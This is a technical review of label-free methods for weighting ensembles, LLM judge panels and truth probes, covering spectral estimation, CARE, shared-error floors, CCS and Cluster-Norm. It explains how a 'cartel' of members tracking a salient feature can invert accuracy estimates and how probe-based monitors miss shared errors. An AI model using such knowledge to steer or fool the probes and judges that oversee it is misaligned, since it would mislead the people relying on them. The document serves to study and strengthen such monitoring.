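Suppose three members with independent errors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on true and false statements alike. The first round estimates their accuracies as how often each agrees with the majority, which is 89%, 85% and 77%. The weaker members look better than they are because their own votes helped form that majority. Later rounds correct this, and with enough statements the estimates converge to the true values.

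Every round increases the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes under the model. But the procedure can stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit even though a better solution exists. The starting guess determines where it stops, so starting from a poor majority vote can lead to a poor solution.

### Reading accuracy from covariances

Parisi and colleagues found a method that needs no starting guess. Write a "true" vote as $+1$ and a "false" vote as $-1$, and let a member's balanced accuracy $\pi$ be the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Member $i$'s average vote is $2\psi_i - 1$ on true statements and $1 - 2\eta_i$ on false ones. The gap between these averages is

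$$2(\psi_i + \eta_i - 1) = 2(2\pi_i - 1)$$

which is zero for a member at chance. Under conditional independence, two members' votes do not covary among the true statements or among the false ones. They covary over the whole dataset only because both members' averages shift between true and false statements. If a share $t$ of the statements is true, the covariance is $t(1-t)$ times the product of the two gaps:

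$$q_{ij} = 4t(1-t)\,(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)$$

Each off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is therefore proportional to the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, which is the structure of a rank-one matrix. Here are the covariances for four members when half the statements are true.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (90% accurate) | – | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
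| B (80%) | 0.48 | – | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C (70%) | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | 0.08 |
| D (60%) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | – |

A user sees the covariances but not the accuracies. Three members are enough to recover them. For A,

$$(2\pi_A - 1)^2 = \frac{q_{AB}\,q_{AC}}{q_{BC}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so $2\pi_A - 1$ is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The fourth member provides a check on the model. The products $q_{AB}\,q_{CD}$, $q_{AC}\,q_{BD}$ and $q_{AD}\,q_{BC}$ should all be equal, and here each is 0.0384.

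Covariances estimated from real data are noisy, so Parisi and colleagues fit all of them at once. They replace the diagonal of the covariance matrix with values that match the pattern and compute the leading eigenvector, whose entries are proportional to $2\pi_i - 1$. Their ensemble, the spectral meta-learner, uses these entries as voting weights. The weights differ less from each other than the optimal weights for independent errors do. A gets 4 times the weight of D, compared with 5.4 times under the optimal rule.

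Reversing the sign of every entry leaves the covariances unchanged, so the table above would look the same if A were right 10% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 40%. Users normally resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most members do better than chance.

The share of true statements also affects the estimates. If 80% of statements are true, every covariance is 0.64 times what it would be with an even split. A user who assumed an even split would put A's accuracy at 82%, but would still rank the members correctly. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed how to recover the share from the votes of three members at a time, provided that errors are independent among any three members as well as between any two. The user can then calculate each member's sensitivity and specificity.

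With 600 statements, the standard error of each covariance is about 0.04, half the covariance between C and D, so weak members are hard to measure. The method still worked well when Parisi and colleagues simulated 600 statements and 100 independent members with balanced accuracies from 0.3 to 0.8. The most accurate member had the largest entry at least 80% of the time. When they combined 33 standard classifiers on 17 real datasets, EM was at least as accurate on every dataset when it started from the spectral answer as from a majority vote. Reliabilities estimated from agreement can also work for language models, since Rozza and colleagues used them in the panel of nine small models that beat its best member.

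### When most members follow a salient feature

The derivation works for any two-valued property that makes the votes independent once its value is fixed, so $t$ and $\pi$ could describe a salient feature instead of truth.

Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B, C and D follow a salient feature instead of truth. Each of the three matches the feature on 90% of statements and departs from it independently of the others. Half the statements are true, half have the feature, and the feature agrees with truth on 60% of all statements. B, C and D are then each right on $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$ of statements.

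Any two of the feature's followers have a covariance of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A is related to them only through the partial agreement between truth and the feature, so its covariance with each is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. The spectral method produces these estimates:

| Member | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 58% |
| B, C and D | 58% | 90% |

The estimates are reversed, and the four-member check does not detect this because all three products are again equal. The resulting weighted vote is right on 59% of statements, compared with 90% for A alone.

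Dawid and Skene's algorithm has the same weakness. In this example, treating the feature as truth fits the votes perfectly, so the wrong answer is the global maximum of the likelihood and a better starting guess cannot help.

Parisi and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a "cartel" of dishonest members pursues its own target. The mathematics does not depend on the members' motives, so it also covers estimators that follow a salient feature. If the target is unrelated to truth, the covariance matrix splits into two parts. The strength of the honest part is proportional to

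$$\sum_i (2\pi_i - 1)^2$$

summed over the honest members. The strength of the cartel's part is the same sum over its members, with $\pi_i$ measuring how well each one matches the cartel's target. With enough data, the spectral method ignores whichever part is weaker. This makes it robust to a small cartel. In simulations where a fifth of the members belonged to one, the spectral ensemble was almost perfect, while the majority vote was far from it.

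However, a small group can have the stronger part if it matches its target closely. Sixteen members that are 70% accurate with independent errors have a strength of $16 \times 0.4^2 = 2.56$. Four members that each match an unrelated feature on 95% of statements have a strength of $4 \times 0.9^2 = 3.24$. With enough data, the spectral method would give the sixteen accurate members no weight and be right half the time. A majority vote of all twenty would be right about 88% of the time. Estimated weights can therefore do much worse than equal weights, particularly if members match a salient feature more consistently than they match the truth.

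### What more unlabelled data cannot settle

The votes of A, B, C and D have two explanations. Either A follows the truth and the other three share a bias, or the other three follow the truth and A is a poor judge. Both explanations predict exactly the same frequency for every combination of votes, so examining the votes three or four at a time would not distinguish them. More unlabelled statements would make the estimates more precise, but A's estimate would still be 58%.

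If several members follow each target, the covariances no longer fit a rank-one pattern, so a user can see that there are two targets. But nothing in the votes identifies either target as the truth.

| Quantity | Can votes alone determine it? |
| --- | --- |
| Which members follow the same target | Yes, if each target has enough followers |
| How closely each member follows its target | Yes, apart from a possible reversal of "true" and "false" |
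| How often the two targets agree | Yes, with the same exception |
| Which target is the truth | No |
| The accuracy of each member and of the ensemble | No |

Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026), in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, describe a related limit for majority votes. If $\bar E$ is the members' average error rate, the error rate of the vote is

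$$E_{\text{vote}} = \bar E - D_{\text{good}} + D_{\text{bad}}$$

$D_{\text{good}}$ is the amount of dissent on questions where the vote is right, and $D_{\text{bad}}$ is the amount where it is wrong. For three independent members with 80% accuracy, the formula gives $0.2 - 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.104$. A user without labels can measure the total dissent, 0.16, but can't split it into $D_{\text{good}}$ and $D_{\text{bad}}$.

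Alves and colleagues tested several such ensembles, including the spectral ones, on simulated particle collisions that might contain signs of new physics. The ensembles usually did somewhat worse than the best single model, but their performance varied less across kinds of signal.

### Grouping members that share a source

One fix is to model the dependence between members. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that each member is an imperfect copy of one of several hidden sources. Members with the same source can make the same mistakes, but the sources are conditionally independent given the truth.

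They find the groups with a version of the check on four members. If $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$ all have different sources, then

$$q_{ij}\,q_{kl} = q_{il}\,q_{kj}$$

If $i$ and $j$ share a source and the other two do not, $q_{ij}$ is usually too large and the equation fails. Jaffe and colleagues score each pair by adding up the size of the failures over all choices of $k$ and $l$, and then cluster the members with high mutual scores. They apply the method for independent members within each group to reconstruct its source, and then across the sources to estimate the truth, so ten near-copies of one classifier count as roughly one vote.

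They tested the method on three datasets from the DREAM challenge, a competition in which laboratories submitted about a hundred programs for finding cancer mutations in DNA. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over the two classes.

| Dataset | Average member | Best member | Majority vote | Model with independent errors | Model with groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
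| S2 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| S3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The model with groups did best of the three ensembles on every dataset and beat the best member on two of them. Jaffe and colleagues also ran a version that assumed independence but used every member's true accuracy. Its error rates matched those of the model that estimated the accuracies. The accuracy estimates were therefore good enough, and the remaining gap came from ignoring the dependence.

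In simulations with 20 members, one group shared a source and the rest were independent. The method performed about as well as one that knew the true model until the group reached six members, after which it had more trouble recovering the groups.

The method also needs at least three sources, because two sources have only one covariance between them, and one covariance can't determine two accuracies. An ensemble in which some members follow the truth and the rest follow one salient feature has only two sources. The user can treat either set of members as the group with a shared bias, and the other set will then look like independent estimates of the truth. Both readings fit the votes equally well. With only A, B, C and D, the method would not detect the group at all, because the equation above also holds when three of the four members share a source.

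The assumption also fails if the same feature influences every source. The sources then make correlated errors, and the second stage can identify that feature instead of truth, as the original method did. This is a serious risk for probes that all read the same model.

### Dependency learning in weak supervision

Engineers face a similar problem in weak supervision, which trains classifiers on labels from many cheap, unreliable sources, such as keyword rules. The best-known system, Snorkel, estimates each source's accuracy and the dependencies between sources before combining their labels. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Later methods calculate the sources' weights directly instead of searching for them, and one, Firebolt, estimates accuracies and correlations without requiring the class balance.

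Some dependencies are direct links between particular members. For example, two rules might search for the same word. To find such links, a user can examine the inverse of the covariance matrix, which statisticians call the precision matrix. If the scores are jointly normal and no hidden variable affects them, an entry is zero whenever two members are independent once all the other members' scores are fixed. A hidden variable that affects many members, such as truth, adds a low-rank pattern across the whole matrix. The precision matrix then has the form

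$$\Theta = S - L$$

where $S$ contains the direct links and is mostly zeros, and $L$ contains the effects of hidden variables. An algorithm can separate the two if there are few direct links and the hidden variables are few and affect many members.

This helps with pairs of near-duplicates but not with a salient feature that influences most of the ensemble. Such a feature is a hidden variable with widespread effects, so it appears in $L$ alongside truth. Zhao and colleagues point out that many label models allow only one hidden variable and treat it as the truth. They prove a bound on how far the omitted factors can distort the estimated weights, which is proportional to the strength of those factors divided by the strength of the truth. The bound applies only if the omitted factors are at most half as strong as the truth, so it does not cover a feature that is more salient than truth.

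### How CARE separates quality from confounders

CARE extends this approach to several hidden factors. Zhao and colleagues designed it for panels of language models that judge the quality of responses. One factor is a response's true quality, and the others are confounders, such as length, that also influence the judges' scores.

The first version, CARE-SVD, splits the precision matrix into $S$ and $L$ and extracts separate factors from $L$. It then selects one factor to represent quality and weights each judge mainly by its loading, which is how strongly the judge's score responds to that factor. Many different sets of factors produce the same $L$, so to extract one set, Zhao and colleagues assume that the factors affect the judges in unrelated patterns and differ in strength.

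CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor as quality because Zhao and colleagues expect quality to cause more shared variation than any confounder. This assumption about the judges and the task cannot be confirmed from the scores. For cases where it may fail, they suggest either choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly, on the theory that a confounder influences only some of them, or comparing the factors with a small set of human ratings. Only the human ratings provide outside evidence. A salient feature other than quality could easily be both the strongest factor and the most evenly shared, and both label-free rules would then select it.

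The second version, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups that are independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It examines the three groups' scores together, which provides information that covariances lack. When there is one quality factor and one confounder, each with two possible values, it can recover the judges' average scores for all four combinations without assuming that the factors have unrelated patterns. But it must still identify which combinations represent high quality, and without labels it uses the strongest factor in $L$ to do this.

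Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with between 11 and 20 small judges, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. On the six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD always had the lowest error. Its largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote. Compared with the best competing method on each dataset, it reduced the error by between 3% and 25%. The results were more mixed on the six datasets with two possible answers. These are the accuracies in per cent:

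| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena: preferred reply | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments: toxicity | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU: better reply | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU: safer reply | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP: preferred reply | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Preferred summary | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

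CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on every dataset, by 3 to 21 percentage points. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three datasets and was not much better than chance on SHP. A user without labels would not know which version to choose. Zhao and colleagues also set aside 15% of the data and used its labels to tune both versions. The comparison shows that CARE improves on other ways of combining judges, but not whether it beats the best single judge, which was not included.

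There is some evidence that the strongest factor is often quality. Four of the datasets with numerical ratings had more than one usable factor, and the strongest factor gave the lowest error on each. In another test, Zhao and colleagues added two human annotators and two simple programs that scored answers by features such as length. The humans loaded mainly on the first factor, while the loadings on the second were concentrated on one of the programs and one very small language model. These are favourable cases, since the judges were told to rate quality and many of them could do so.

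Zhao and colleagues also simulated a case where the assumption is false. In each of three groups of 12 judges, eight responded only to the confounder and three only to quality. As the confounder grew stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but it received the correct grouping of the judges and a small set of labels that identified which recovered combinations meant high quality.

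## Finding shared errors through contradictions

The pattern of agreement between estimators cannot show which of them follow the truth, but contradictions can sometimes show that an estimator is wrong. If an estimator accepts both the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger, it has made a mistake, and a user can see this without comparing the numbers. If two estimators each accept both claims, they share a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used such contradictions in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to measure part of the error that two estimators share.

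### False agreement

Gorbett and colleagues compare pairs of readers, where a reader is either a model's own yes-or-no answer or a probe on its activations. Each reader accepts or rejects each claim. False agreement occurs when both readers accept the same false claim. Its rate is the share of false claims that both accept, which is the double fault restricted to false claims. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses the term "false consensus" when a whole panel of language-model judges accepts the same false claim. A system that sends only disagreements to a human reviewer cannot catch these errors.

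Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two readers accept, and let $\rho$ be their error correlation on those claims. The rate of false agreement is then

$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the rate at which independent readers would both accept a false claim, and the second is what the correlation adds. Two readers that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.375, both accept 4% + 6% = 10% of them. If the user replaces one with a reader that accepts 40% of false claims but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other reader's, the two still both accept 8% + 2% = 10%.

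Even when $\rho$ is unknown, the error rates set limits, called the Fréchet bounds:

$$\text{FA} \le \min(p_1, p_2), \qquad \text{FA} \ge \max(p_1 + p_2 - 1,\; 0)$$

The readers cannot share more errors than the better one makes, and they must share some if their error rates add up to more than 100%. These limits are often far apart. Readers with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong about 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, but they could both be wrong about as many as 5%. In that case, the worse reader repeats every mistake the better one makes, so comparing their answers reveals none of those mistakes.

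Calculating the bounds requires labels. The lower bound is rarely useful, and was zero for every pair of probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested.

### The consistency floor

Contradictions give a lower bound on error without needing labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) had already used them to test single models. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give them at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has made at least one bad forecast, though the user can't tell which. The same approach found errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain positions, which should not affect the outcome, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

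Gorbett and colleagues extend this idea to two readers:

1. Pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true.
2. Have each reader judge both claims separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both readers accept both claims.
4. Divide by the number of pairs.

The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both readers accept both claims. Exactly one claim in each pair is false, so readers who accept both have accepted the false one, and the floor can never exceed the rate of false agreement. In the paper's example, two readers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. This gives a floor of 6%, which can be computed without labels.

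The method could also cover larger ensembles, which Gorbett and colleagues suggest as a next step. If every member accepts both claims in a pair, every member is wrong about the false one. The share of such pairs is a lower bound on how often all members are wrong about a false claim, which limits the accuracy of any vote on false claims.

The guarantee holds only if the two claims in each pair cannot both be true. If both are true, accepting both is correct, but the floor still includes an error for that pair. Users would usually have to write the complements themselves, so they would need to check for this.

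### Why shared flips are invisible

In the other four pairs of the example, at least one reader accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. A shared flip, in which both readers flip the same pair, looks exactly like agreement on the truth.

To prove this, take any pair and call its claims A and B. The user sees the verdicts but not which claim is true. There are three cases:

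| Claims that both readers accept | If A is true | If B is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | False agreement on B | False agreement on A |
| Only A | No false agreement | False agreement on A |
| Neither | No false agreement | No false agreement |

In the second row, the same verdicts are correct in one column and a shared error in the other. (The case where both accept only B is the same with the columns swapped.) The verdicts give no evidence about which column applies, and the answer can differ from pair to pair. The true rate of shared errors can therefore lie anywhere from the share of pairs in the first row, which is the consistency floor, to the combined share of the first two rows.

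Suppose that in the example 6 of the 100 pairs fall in the first row, 84 in the second and 10 in the third. False agreement could then be anywhere from 6% to 90%. It is actually 10%, because the readers accept the same false claim in 4 of the 84 pairs. If the true and false claims were swapped in all 84, false agreement would be 86%, but the readers' verdicts would not change. More unlabelled claims would not narrow the range. Afrin and Shihab proved the equivalent result for judges that give graded scores.

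### How much the floor caught

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They used mass-mean probes, which read activations along the line from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones, and logistic probes, which are ordinary linear classifiers. Both learn from truth labels, so these results are only indirect evidence about label-free estimators.

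Four of the datasets provided complements, but only those in the dataset from *The Geometry of Truth* are logical opposites. For the other three, Gorbett and colleagues used opposite answers to a question (BoolQ), opposite claims about whether one text follows from another (RTE) and opposite descriptions of a film review (IMDB). This table gives the percentage of false agreement that the floor certified.

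| Reader | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs, own threshold | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| Outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Mass-mean probes, trained on one claim per pair | 81 | 20 | 46 | 32 |
| Mass-mean probes, trained on both | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |
| Logistic probes, trained on one claim per pair | 98 | 62 | 60 | 59 |
| Logistic probes, trained on both | 48 | 37 | 39 | 37 |

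The figures in the first row are high partly because models tend to answer "yes" too readily, which makes them accept both claims. In the second row, Gorbett and colleagues removed this bias by raising the threshold for "yes" until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, and the floor then caught much less.

Training on both claims in each pair teaches a probe to give them opposite verdicts. In all but one case, this reduced the share of errors that the floor could certify. On BoolQ, 73% of the false agreements between mass-mean probes trained this way were shared flips. A low floor can therefore mean either that two readers share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent within each pair.

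A user may care more about how often an agreed claim is false. On BoolQ, RTE and IMDB, when two models' matched outputs accepted the same claim, it was false 8% to 37% of the time, depending on the dataset. The certified floor on this rate was 2% to 11%. For probes, the rate was 5% to 22% and the certified floor was 0.5% to 5%.

### Accuracy matters more than independence

Probes had less false agreement than outputs, even with the thresholds matched. The decomposition shows why, with values given as percentages of false claims, averaged over all five datasets.

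| Readers | False agreement | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 13.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Mass-mean probes | 9.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Outputs, matched to logistic probes | 14.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Logistic probes | 8.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the middle column, which depends only on accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors, with an average correlation of 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for matched outputs. This may be because both probes in a pair learned from the same labelled claims. Training them on separate halves of the data did not change false agreement. It lowered the error correlation by 0.04 for logistic probes and did not measurably change it for mass-mean probes.

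Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly lowers false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from below 1% to 29%. On BoolQ, the two models with the least correlated errors falsely agreed on 12.8% of false claims because they were less accurate than the best pair, which falsely agreed on 6.3%.

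### When the Dawid–Skene ceiling fails

Two readers can't agree on a wrong answer more often than the better reader is wrong. Estimating the better reader's error rate from agreement alone would therefore give an upper limit on false agreement without using labels. Gorbett and colleagues made such an estimate with Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which can mistake shared errors for correct answers.

Measured false agreement exceeded this supposed ceiling in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset for outputs, 130 for mass-mean probes and 74 for logistic probes. On IMDB it exceeded the ceiling for about two thirds of model pairs with outputs and both kinds of probe, while on BoolQ it never did with logistic probes.

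### Ranking the hidden errors

The floor measures how common certain errors are, but most hidden errors are in pairs that look fine. Gorbett and colleagues therefore tried to rank the claims that both probes accept by how likely they are to be false, so a person could check the most suspicious first.

Their false-agreement detector is a linear classifier that reads both models' activations and learns from labelled examples of false agreement. A simpler score, the margin, uses only the two probes' existing scores $b_1$ and $b_2$:

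$$-\min\left(\left|b_1 - \tfrac12\right|,\; \left|b_2 - \tfrac12\right|\right)$$

It ranks a claim as more suspicious when the less confident probe is closer to 0.5. For instance, a claim with scores of 0.95 and 0.55 ranks above one with scores of 0.80 and 0.75. The table gives average AUROCs for mass-mean probes. In the last column, the probes and the detector were trained on the other four datasets. That column also includes a somewhat different set of model pairs.

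| Dataset | Margin | Detector, same dataset | Detector, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry of Truth | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| IMDB | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| BoolQ | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

When trained on labels from the same dataset, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 with mass-mean probes, compared with 0.71 for the margin. With logistic probes, the detector averaged 0.73 and the margin 0.77. When trained on labels from other datasets, the detector did worse than the margin, which needs no extra labels, averaging 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic probes. In 67 of 428 cases with mass-mean probes, this transferred detector did worse than chance, with an AUROC as low as 0.11, so a reviewer following its ranking would have checked mostly true claims first.

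A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Ordinary logistic truth probes trained on the same dataset did better still, with an average AUROC of 0.90, so the best way to find the errors shared by two weak estimators was to use a stronger estimator.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. A detector that measures variation between samples did no better than chance on these errors, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer improved detection in every test. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on that model reached 0.825, a probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874, and the two combined reached 0.879.

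So most of that gain came from the stronger reader, which fits Gorbett and colleagues' result. The two studies also looked at different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors Qwen2.5-14B made consistently, so it had a good chance of catching the rest. Gorbett and colleagues looked only for errors that both readers had already made.

### What this means for CCS

CCS penalises contradictions directly, so the floor should detect few errors in a CCS probe. If the probe accepts both halves of a contrast pair, both probabilities exceed 0.5, and the confidence term alone exceeds $0.5^2 = 0.25$. A probe with an average loss of $L$ therefore accepts both halves in less than a fraction $4L$ of the pairs, or less than 1.2% at a loss of 0.003.

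Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS-style probes on statements paired with their negations, the same kind of pairs the floor uses. One probe had a loss of 0.003 but was right only 56.8% of the time. Its average score was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect negation instead of truth. Two probes like this would agree on the wrong answer in about half of all pairs, but the floor on their shared errors would be close to zero.

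With the usual "Yes" and "No" endings, however, the loss does not prevent a probe from accepting both a statement and its separately worded opposite. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measured this with a contradiction index for pairs of harmful and harmless statements. If $p$ and $\bar p$ are a probe's scores for the two statements, the index is

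$$p(\text{Yes})\,\bar p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})\,\bar p(\text{No})$$

The index is 0 for a probe that confidently accepts one statement and rejects the other, and 0.5 for a probe that gives every input a score of 0.5. In larger models, at layers where CCS separated the statements with at least 75% accuracy, the median index was 0.41. Contradictions that the floor could catch might explain this value, but low-confidence scores can also produce it. For example, a probe that scores one statement 0.7 and its opposite 0.3, with the scores reversed for "No", has an index of 0.42 even though it accepts only one of the two statements.

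When Gorbett and colleagues tested CCS, they measured false agreement and how well the detector ranked it, but not the floor. They first had to change how they chose among training runs. Burns and colleagues' rule of choosing the run with the lowest loss can pick a useless probe, because a probe that reads only the final "Yes" or "No" can reach a loss of about 0.0001, while probes that tracked truth had losses of about 0.01. Gorbett and colleagues therefore rejected runs whose scores barely varied between claims, in addition to subtracting averages as usual. Without this filter, the AUROC for one model and dataset ranged from 0.43 to 0.98 depending on how they split the data. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* also reports that CCS's performance varies with the random starting point.

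CCS worked poorly on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, with an AUROC for truth between 0.48 and 0.58. Pairs of CCS probes falsely agreed on 17.3% of false claims when neither model was a base model and on 24.4% when both were. These rates are well above the roughly 9% for supervised probes, but they exclude cases with fewer than 20 false agreements, which exaggerates the difference.

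The trained detector ranked the CCS probes' false agreements well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 when neither model was a base model and 0.88 when both were, but it needs labels. The margin can be used without them, though it may work less well for CCS than for supervised probes. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the confidence term in the CCS loss rewards a probe for turning scores of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is, so a high score from a CCS probe is weak evidence that the claim is safe to accept.

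## Making members fail differently and choosing among them

Contradictions can expose some shared errors but do not remove them. To remove them, a user has to make the members err on different statements or choose better among the available members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, choosing a model that answered correctly whenever there was one would have beaten the best single model by 8 percentage points.

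The main remedies differ in how much they need beyond unlabelled statements.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | Outside information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster-Norm | Activations for contrast pairs | Activations with salient features suppressed | None |
| Forced disagreement | Labelled data from one setting, unlabelled data from another | One classifier chosen from several | Labels from both settings |
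| Greedy selection | Votes of all candidate models | A small panel and a rule for combining its votes | Thousands of labels for the task |
| Selection by generative process | Models' replies to unrelated prompts | A panel of models | None |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Votes, and predictions of other members' votes | One answer per question | What members know about how others answer |

### Removing the salient feature

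Cluster-Norm, the method of Laurito and colleagues, changes the activations before the user trains a probe:

1. Average the two activation vectors in each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, shift and rescale the "Yes" vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1, and do the same separately for the "No" vectors.
4. Train CCS, a principal-component probe or another label-free probe on the result.

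In the earlier example with "banana" and "shed", subtracting averages over the whole dataset left the distracting feature in place. But within the banana cluster, every "positive" text has a value of +1 along the feature's direction, so subtracting the cluster's average removes the feature.

This subtraction preserves information about truth only if each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews. If a cluster contained only favourable ones, the subtraction would remove that information too. Laurito and colleagues cluster the pair averages because the two halves of a pair give opposite answers, so their average should carry little information about which is true. They say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

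A salient feature that often agrees with truth causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose truth is +1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. If the clusters follow a feature that agrees with truth on 80% of statements, the variance of truth within each cluster is 0.64. If the feature agrees with truth on 98%, the variance is only 0.08. The rescaling in step 3 may not restore much of the lost variance, because each coordinate of an activation usually mixes truth with other features.

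These are the average accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Probe | Usual method | Cluster-Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | Principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% |

Even the best of these results is well below the supervised probe's accuracy. On CommonClaim, where accuracy depended on the prompt's wording, Cluster-Norm changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

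Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve either probe when Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems that included a professor's opinion. The kind of distraction may explain why. Alice's opinion is always one of two words, which should make clusters easy to find. But the professor's answer is a different number in each problem, and a probe goes wrong by tracking whether that number matches response 1, so clusters of similar activations may not separate matches from mismatches. This was only one dataset, but a user without labels could not have known that the method had failed on it.

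Cluster-Norm also does not make members differ. If a user applies it to a whole ensemble and a salient feature remains, every member can still track that feature.

### Forcing classifiers to disagree

A user can train one classifier on each plausible feature and use a few labels to choose between them, instead of removing a misleading feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both fit these photos perfectly. They give different answers for a cow in the desert, so the label of one such photo shows which classifier to keep.

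The method trains a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a classifier. It minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i)$$

The first term makes every head fit the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable helps predict another, and it is zero if they are independent. The third term discourages a head from giving every item the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms.

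Rewarding disagreement directly would not work, because one head could reverse the other's answers while using the same feature. Penalizing the mutual information between their answers avoids this, because it is as high for heads that always disagree as for heads that always agree (1 bit if the two answers are equally common).

The user then labels the items on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In one test, the labelled photos showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. The table gives the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

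| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
| --- | --- |
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the better one | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to disagree, keeping the better one | 82.4% |

Selection alone barely helped, probably because both ordinary networks had learned the background. The full method used four labels from the new setting and beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

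It did less well on photos of faces where the misleading feature did not match the label perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for another method tuned using labels for the misleading feature. Without those labels, the other method reached only 40.6%.

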